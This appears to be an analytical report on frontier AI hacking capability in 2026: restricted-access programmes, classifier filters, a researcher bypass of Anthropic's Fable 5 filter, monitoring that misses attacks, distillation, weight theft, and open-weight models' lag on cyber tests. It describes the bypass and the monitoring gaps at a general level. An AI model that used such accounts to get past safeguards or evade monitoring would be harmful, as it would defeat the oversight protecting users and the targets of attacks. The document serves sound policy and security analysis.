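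In June, Epoch AI, an independent research group, combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The interval for Mythos Preview is wide, but even its lower end would be a real jump. According to Epoch AI, some testers had found the two models about equal because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

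The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had also started spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security company AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

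Epoch AI concluded that the model was better at searching for flaws mostly because it produced fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered, which saves defenders time. The model improved more at writing exploits, the ability an attacker would want most. This supports Anthropic's caution even if the publicity exaggerated the model's other advances.

### From a closed list to a public model with filters

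On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards needed for a public release. It released Claude Fable 5 a week later. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic kept for selected partners, but it has different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 redirects certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

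Smaller AI systems called classifiers make this decision by checking requests and replies for signs of danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A programmer looking for bugs in their own code may therefore get the weaker model, but someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material.

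Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past part of this filter and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one. Their report prompted a US export directive, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for all users on 12 June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more ordinary programming, and it restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

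Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor because less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit. This is a good argument that the bypass added little risk, since an attacker could have got the same help from a model that is free to download. The argument applies less to future bypasses, and Anthropic itself thinks making a model fully resistant is probably impossible. It aims to make bypasses require a lot of effort and to find the serious ones first.

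The restricted tier still exists, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the current version at $8 and $40 per million tokens for vetted organisations, about a third of the original price. Security teams now also have to apply for the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's general-purpose models, because within months one of these overtook a model that Anthropic had thought too risky to sell openly. In the company's results for a test of complete attack scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6%, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%.

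### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, was built around levels of access. When it began in May 2026, CyberScoop described a standard model for general work, a version for security professionals, and a more capable one for specialised tasks under controlled conditions. OpenAI reorganised the programme on 10 August, days after delaying a stronger model, Astra, because of the hacking ability it showed in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders had complained that the leading models refused too many of their requests.

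OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out the two new levels. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. On OpenAI's own set of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue completed 2%. For this kind of work, then, nearly all the extra freedom came from retraining the model rather than removing the filters.

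Both organisations and approved individuals can join Daybreak, whereas Glasswing began with a list of institutions. Applicants have to prove their identity, make legal declarations about their work and accept monitoring. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password much less useful. Security firms can use the models on behalf of their customers, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access stays with the firm.

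OpenAI has put more emphasis on supplying fixes with its reports. Its *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects, 661 finished patches and 458 that maintainers have accepted. These figures cover a different period and mix of flaws from Anthropic's, so they do not show which programme works better. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, operators of critical infrastructure and similar groups. Few of these could have joined the first Glasswing list.

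### What a hosted service allows

Both programmes rely on controls, such as customer verification and monitoring, that a developer has only when it offers a model as a hosted service. A developer can verify only what it has prepared to check about its customers. In June, Anthropic suspended everyone's access because the directive applied to foreign nationals and the company had no quick way to identify them. To monitor use, Anthropic now keeps traffic with its Mythos-class models for 30 days, with some exceptions. This includes traffic from business customers whose data it would otherwise not store.

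Anthropic's correction to Fable 5's filter applied to every user at once, which no developer can achieve with published weights. Anthropic could also withdraw two models from all their users, including the defenders, who lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

Monitoring works badly when an attack looks like ordinary security work. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models together flagged ten violations. According to Uren, this is because nobody can tell a criminal from a hired tester without knowing more about the person. That is a reason to doubt filters, but also to verify users, since an identity check supplies some of the information missing from the request.

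### Theft of the weights

Anyone who stole the weights would bypass all these controls. Stealing the weights of Fable 5 would be equivalent to stealing those of Mythos 5, because the two share a model and the classifiers run separately on Anthropic's service.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of security. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to withstand professional crime groups or dishonest employees, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, claims only that such security "could plausibly thwart" those operations.

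Developers have told the public little about which level they have reached, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, had to offer a personal estimate. This leaves a large gap in the case for restricted access. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft, but this is weak reassurance because attackers would try to leave no trace.

Know-how can also leak without the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that an important idea about how to train a model may be spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some ideas can be passed on in a short conversation. The recipient would still have to train a model, so such a leak helps rival developers much more than it helps a criminal gang.

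### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the terms of service, but it doesn't require breaking into the competitor's systems.

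In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three. Bans had limited effect because the companies that resold access replaced each closed account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The evidence comes from Anthropic's records and, in some cases, from other companies that had seen the same accounts.

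Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo of 23 April made similar accusations against mostly China-based groups. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander", and a commentary from Fudan University described the memo as a sign of American unease about China's progress. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios went further and said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

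In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) doubts that distillation explains much of Kimi K3's quality. He cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose employer would gain from the accusation, and the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks distillation is becoming less important as training methods change. The timing is another reason for doubt, because the public could use Fable 5 for only three days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. That left very little time to build a model around Fable 5's answers, but Moonshot could have added them late in training, and MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a prepared company can collect many answers in a few days.

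Moonshot's Kimi K3 does not seem to have acquired Mythos's skill at hacking. British and American government testers found that it got 32% of the way through a set of exploit-writing tasks on average, compared with 76% for the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's classifiers may be the reason, because a company distilling a model can copy only the answers it receives, and Fable 5 withholds answers about advanced hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since Kimi K3 might have had less training on such tasks. If it is right, the classifiers protect against copying as well as direct misuse.

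### Whether the delay is worth having

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could use the time before similar models became widely available. In June 2026, it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

Uren considers the debate moot because open-weight models are already good enough for routine hacking and their safeguards are easy to remove. He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk.

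Uren's evidence is strongest for routine attacks. The hacker who broke into 14 companies used models that were no longer among the best, and Uren thinks an open model would now work as well. But he accepts that attackers cannot yet simply tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. The model he discusses in most detail, Kimi 2.5, was weaker than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill in which Epoch AI found Mythos Preview furthest ahead. In July, more than three months after the announcement, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of the 41 tasks in the government test, while the leading US models achieved it on 20. So the restriction probably delayed the spread of the most dangerous skill, though it did nothing to limit the skills used in routine attacks.

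A delay of some months helps only if defenders fix flaws in that time. Even a short head start can have a lasting effect, because a fixed flaw stays fixed whatever model an attacker later obtains. In May, however, about 4,450 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious in open-source software were still waiting for a careful check, and only a tiny share of the organisations at risk had access to the model. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

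Uren and Anthropic agree that defenders need to hurry. They disagree about whether the benefits of strict safeguards on closed models outweigh the drawbacks in the meantime. One drawback is that the filters also block legitimate requests from defenders.

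## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking tests

How long defenders have to prepare depends largely on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of this lag for hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Other testers have found similar lags using different methods, but the lag varies a good deal between models and kinds of task.

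### Matching scores to release dates

AISI measures the lag by finding an older closed model that scores about as well as the open-weight one and counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so its lag was four months. A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex gave the same lag.

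The comparison uses 70 tasks, including finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking weak encryption, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to complete them.

| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A data analyst, for example, with little knowledge of security | 18 |
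| Apprentice | One to three years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Three to ten years | 19 |
| Expert | More than ten years | 8 |

Each model made five attempts at every task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, so its average did not come only from easy tasks, though the expert level had just eight tasks, too few to show much. AISI repeated the test with its full set of 96 tasks and a token limit twenty times higher, and the same closed models were still the closest matches. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

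A lag measured this way applies to the day the open-weight model is released. It then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. A month after its release, GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed model, but that model was by then five months old. Estimates made at release, like AISI's, therefore tend to be shorter than the average lag over the whole year.

The lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in skill is. By the time GLM-5.2 appeared, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

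### Whole attacks on a simulated network

Short tasks do not test whether a model can combine many skills over hours of work, as an intruder has to. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build for practice attacks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", models attempt the 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. Each model makes ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

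GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old, and the upper end of AISI's estimate comes from this result. On average, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. V4-Pro's lag on this test must therefore be longer than seven months, although AISI's headline range covers both models.

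Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can look strong while lacking some of the "generalization magic juice" of proprietary ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells proprietary models. AISI is more cautious, since its records show where a model stalled but not whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or could not keep a long plan going. If planning is the problem, a better agent harness might shrink the lag without anyone training a new model. AISI also gives its range results less weight than its short-task results because it has only a few ranges.

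Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a month later. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together and published the results on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights. The table combines figures from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with AISI's earlier results for two Claude models.

| Model | Weights | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
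|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Best US models | Closed | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The two institutes did not say how many months Kimi K3 trails closed models. By AISI's method, its average puts it just above Opus 4.6, which was five months old at the time. But Kimi K3 also finished the attack once, which Opus 4.6 never did. With one success in ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. That success does prove that a model whose weights anyone can now download can complete the attack.

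UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, as AISI had earlier concluded about Mythos Preview. A real network could be much harder to attack. The simulated one had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had put in a route for the attacker to find. Closed models had the same advantages, so these simplifications probably distort estimates of the lag less than estimates of the chance that an attack succeeds. They might still affect the lag, because a model that makes more failed attempts would set off more alarms on a defended network.

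Irregular, a private security company, tested its own copy of Kimi K3 on three sets of problems. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve one of its multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model could do this at the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026, so the lag was again a matter of months. Kimi K3's result is still well short of the best scores. On the same scenarios, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5 completed 36.7%, according to figures Epoch AI collected from Anthropic.

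In Irregular's hardest set of tests, models look for flaws in real targets. Kimi K3 made progress on these tests but produced no result that Irregular could verify. Irregular thinks open-weight models now trail closed ones less in basic security knowledge than in reliability, meaning the ability to recover from setbacks and turn a partial finding into a finished one.

### Why a cheap run can be an expensive attack

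AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones, using all 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices. The same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could therefore run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus.

These prices are misleading if the models succeed at different rates. The average cost of a success is the cost of a run divided by the chance that it succeeds. The table shows this with invented numbers.

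| Cost of a run | Chance of success | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 80% | $100 |
| $40 | 10% | $400 |
| $1 | 0.5% | $200 |
| $1 | 0% | No success at any price |

In this example, the model that costs $1 a run is twice as expensive per success as the one that costs $80 a run. The calculation also assumes that failures are random. If V4-Pro cannot do a particular step, it will probably fail there in all 71 runs. On a real network, each failure might also alert the victim.

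AISI reported no complete attack by any of the four models in its price comparison, so nobody can work out their cost per success on The Last Ones. Cost per step is a rough substitute. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps for $85, or about $5.30 a step, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps for $46, or about $4.20 a step. GLM-5.2 is therefore 46% cheaper per run but only about 21% cheaper per step. Even the 21% may overstate GLM-5.2's price advantage, because it stopped before some of the steps that Opus 4.6 completed.

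AISI made a fairer comparison using only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Models compared | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

Open-weight models are cheaper for work they can do reliably, and V4-Pro is cheaper by a factor of about 45. However, this comparison leaves out every task on which the open-weight model sometimes fails. The savings would matter most to a criminal who repeats a simple attack against many victims, and least to a group that needs one difficult intrusion to work.

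Cost per run is easy to confuse with cost per successful run. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports "about $42 per successful run" for Moonshot's newer model, but a heading in the same article gives "about $42 a run" beside a success rate of three in ten. If the heading were right, each success would cost about $140.

### Running the largest models privately

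AISI's prices are for hosted services. A group that wants to use an open-weight model without being monitored has to buy or rent enough hardware to run it itself, so those per-token prices don't apply.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Irregular, but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces computation but saves much less memory. The next token may need a different part of the model, so all the weights normally have to stay within quick reach. At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them just to hold the model. The largest of the leaked Llama models was about a fortieth of the size.

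In April 2026, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* estimated that running a model with 8 trillion weights, a guess at the size of Mythos Preview, would take roughly 100 H100s and cost about $10,000 a day. At the same rate, Kimi K3 would cost about $3,500 a day. This figure is rough because newer chips have more memory and a working system needs memory for more than the weights.

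Storing each weight less precisely also reduces the hardware needed. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on rented servers using a version with one byte per weight instead of two, which seems to be the version Z.ai offers customers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this version reproduced the developer's published scores on two general tests, so the compression apparently did little to reduce performance.

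Running Kimi K3 for a week would cost $24,500, at $3,500 a day. Few hobbyists could pay that, but the five criminals in Zhang's example profile could, since they have at least $50,000 and up to a week to spend. They would also need to know how to run a model across dozens of chips, or hire someone who did. Interconnects argued on these grounds that a tool like Mythos would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

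Nathan Lambert returned to the subject in his newsletter in October, after a series of critical flaws became public. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described this as the moment when the hacking risks of AI models "started to materialize". The hardware barrier to any given level of skill is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. That finding concerned general ability, so small models might take longer to catch up in hacking. But even as the largest open-weight models get harder to run, smaller ones may be reaching the level the largest had the year before.

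### Why the estimates differ

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. It used different tests from AISI and combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. It then assumes that

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

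and looks for the scores that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI rescales the ability scores so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

The method can compare models that took different sets of tests, which is useful because few models have taken all of them. But a single score can hide uneven abilities. In CAISI's test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. In a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 led with 71%, followed by Mythos Preview with 66% and GLM-5.2 with 39%. The measured lag depends partly on which skills the testers include and how many tests they have for each.

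In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months using its index of about fifteen hacking tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) compares the closed models with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index. The index includes AISI's short tasks and two of AISI's ranges, so Epoch AI's result is not fully independent of AISI's. But the index gives more weight to exploit writing, where Mythos Preview had jumped furthest ahead. It would therefore probably show a longer lag than AISI's short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 only had to catch up with a model from before the jump. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, treats GLM-5.3 as having reached the same kind of exploit building as Mythos Preview after about five months.

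Models can also be compared by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that each model completes half the time. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, another writer's account of an issue of Clark's newsletter, describes a study that did this with help from ten security professionals. By this measure, the best models managed tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai, was 5.7 months behind.

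| Tester | Open-weight model | Lag in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 | 70 short tasks |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 | Simulated network |
| AISI | V4-Pro | 5 | 70 short tasks |
| AISI | V4-Pro | More than 7 | Simulated network |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 | Score combined from several tests |
| Study in *Import AI 452* | GLM-5 | 5.7 | Length of tasks in human time |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Index of about fifteen tests |

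Estimates differ on whether open-weight models trail closed ones by less in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's tests put GLM-5.2's general ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, a longer lag than CAISI found in hacking. Epoch AI found an average general lag of four months in the first part of 2026, shorter than its later figure for hacking. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general lag at four to eight months, a range that includes both figures.

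Estimates of the gap also depend on whether developers could see the tests in advance. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that the general gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Developers can practise for a public test, and its answers may end up in a model's training data. CAISI found a similar difference in programming. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on a test CAISI had written and kept private, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

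Testing conditions can also make open-weight models look worse than they are. Many testers use outside hosts, and *How far behind are open models* warns that some hosts may run the models badly. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly, which would make the true lag a little shorter than the published one.

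### What happened after July

Results since July suggest that open-weight models repeated the jumps of the spring after roughly the usual delay. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, four and five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.

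The risk from open-weight models can grow quickly even if their lag stays constant, because the closed models they trail keep improving. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. They succeeded in every run they completed, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could do the same in the first half of 2027.

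For an attacker, though, the relevant comparison is with what a closed service will actually do. AISI and CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the leading US models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. The open-weight models had far fewer protections. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mainly those in reverse engineering.

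An unvetted user might therefore get more help with an advanced exploit from an open-weight model that is six months behind than from the newest closed one. For routine attacks the difference is smaller, because closed models' safeguards often miss them, as they did with the hacker who attacked at least 14 companies.

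## GLM-5.3: a two-week delay before the weights were published

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model, then published them on 28 August. The delay was a short version of the head start for defenders that Commey compares with other release policies. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, whom Baptista and Chen quote in a Reuters report, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Wagner saw this as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more sophisticated in managing the risks of open weights.

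### From announcement to publication

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings, other users would then get access through Z.ai's service, and the company would publish the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. In practice, the stages overlapped. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, written on the day of the announcement, reports that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a subscription cost between $18 and $168 a month. The public could therefore use GLM-5.3 during the delay, but only where Z.ai could see what they were doing.

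On its own service, Z.ai screened requests, monitored the model's work and planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thought this type of safety "barely matters when true open-weights are coming".

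It is unclear what the partners tested or what Z.ai changed as a result. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores and test settings but not the partners' findings. Z.ai itself seems to have decided to publish the weights, and it announced the approximate date before the partners had finished. Testing with a fixed end date can still find problems worth fixing, but it is hard to know whether any finding would have made Z.ai withhold the weights. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article from KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

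The licence lets people use, change, share and sell the model. KIberblick found one unusual clause, which requires companies that offer AI models as a hosted service and have annual revenue above $10 billion, including affiliates, to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. The clause therefore covers the largest cloud companies, which could add their own safeguards, but not a small group with a private copy.

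GLM-5.3 is also much easier to run privately than Kimi K3. It has 753 billion weights, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3, so eleven H100 chips could hold it at roughly one byte per weight. At the rate used earlier for Kimi K3, that would cost around $1,100 a day. KIberblick notes that a more heavily compressed version would only just fit on a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000, though compression can make a model less capable.

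KIberblick argues that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford such hardware could have bought access to a hosted model for $20. That is a fair point about money, but the provider of a hosted model monitors its use and can cancel the subscription, which probably matters more to a criminal than the price.

### The flaws found before the launch

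Z.ai and its partners had begun looking for vulnerabilities before the two-week delay began. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities took part, along with security companies and laboratories including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Some of them may also have tested the model during the delay.

On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of the flaws found. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that on 18 August the ledger contained 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated high or critical. Only 53 were listed as disclosed, and the finders were still keeping the details of the other 2,383 secret.

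noze calls this a coordinated disclosure programme. In such a programme, the finder reports a flaw privately to the maker, so the makers should have been told or been due to hear. The ledger's totals do not show how many makers had received a report by 28 August, or how many had issued a fix. Anthropic's figures for open-source projects were more useful in this respect because they gave the number of flaws at each stage, from first report to repair.

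The total is also a poor measure of GLM-5.3's own ability. Axios attributes the flaws to Z.ai's "GLM models" in general, and more than half the entries came from one company, Clouditera Security. Specialists still had to sort real flaws from false leads. noze cites an earlier research project in which AI systems produced 759 crashes that looked promising, from which human reviewers confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, about one for every 84 crashes.

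To keep helping defenders, Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, and said it would audit selected open-source projects. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web hosting company Vercel, expected the model's low cost to make it "a boon for defensive security work", according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

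### What the scores measure

Z.ai's results show a modest gain over GLM-5.2 in confirming flaws and a much larger one in exploiting them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

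CyberGym consists of 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in open-source programs. Each one requires the model to produce an input that triggers a known flaw. News reports often described this as finding vulnerabilities, but noze points out that triggering a known flaw is a different task from discovering a new one. The score also depends on how much information the testers give the model. In an older experiment, one model solved 3.45% of the tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Z.ai's model card does not specify how much information Z.ai provided in its test.

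GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, but it led Fable 5 by only about 11 tasks out of 1,507. Z.ai ran the test once, so another run could easily reverse their order.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can take an attack once it knows about a flaw. Its 41 tasks use past vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. A model earns credit for each of 16 abilities, from causing a crash to making the target run any instructions the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is the average share of these abilities it demonstrated, not the share of flaws it fully exploited. The GLM-5.2 baseline seems sound, since UK AISI and CAISI had also measured that model at 24%.

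ExploitGym counts completed attacks across 869 tasks involving ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many tasks as its predecessor under both time limits, but fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. KrASIA reports that Z.ai considered the model better at finding and confirming vulnerabilities than at exploiting them or carrying out whole operations.

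Z.ai's model card lists the Anthropic figures under Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen give the same figures for Mythos 5. If the model card is right, the table may understate what Mythos 5 can do, because Fable 5 passes some requests about hacking to a weaker model.

Comparing GLM-5.3 with models that attackers could already download gives a better estimate of its marginal risk. Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since late July, scored 80.0% on CyberGym and 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's table. Releasing GLM-5.3 therefore added little to the ability of downloadable models to trigger known bugs, but a good deal to their ability to exploit them.

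### A new model on an old base

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai says every gain came from post-training, the further training of a finished base model. The company gave the model long programming tasks in simulated workspaces and rewarded successful attempts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai needed more workspaces than its developers could build, so AI agents built some of them. A separate AI system checked that each task was solvable before grading the model's work.

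Axios reports that Z.ai specifically let the model practise security tasks, although the company calls the resulting hacking skill "emergent", which could suggest that it appeared by accident. Z.ai evidently wanted a model better at finding vulnerabilities, but it seems not to have foreseen how quickly the skill would grow, or that the largest gains would come in exploitation.

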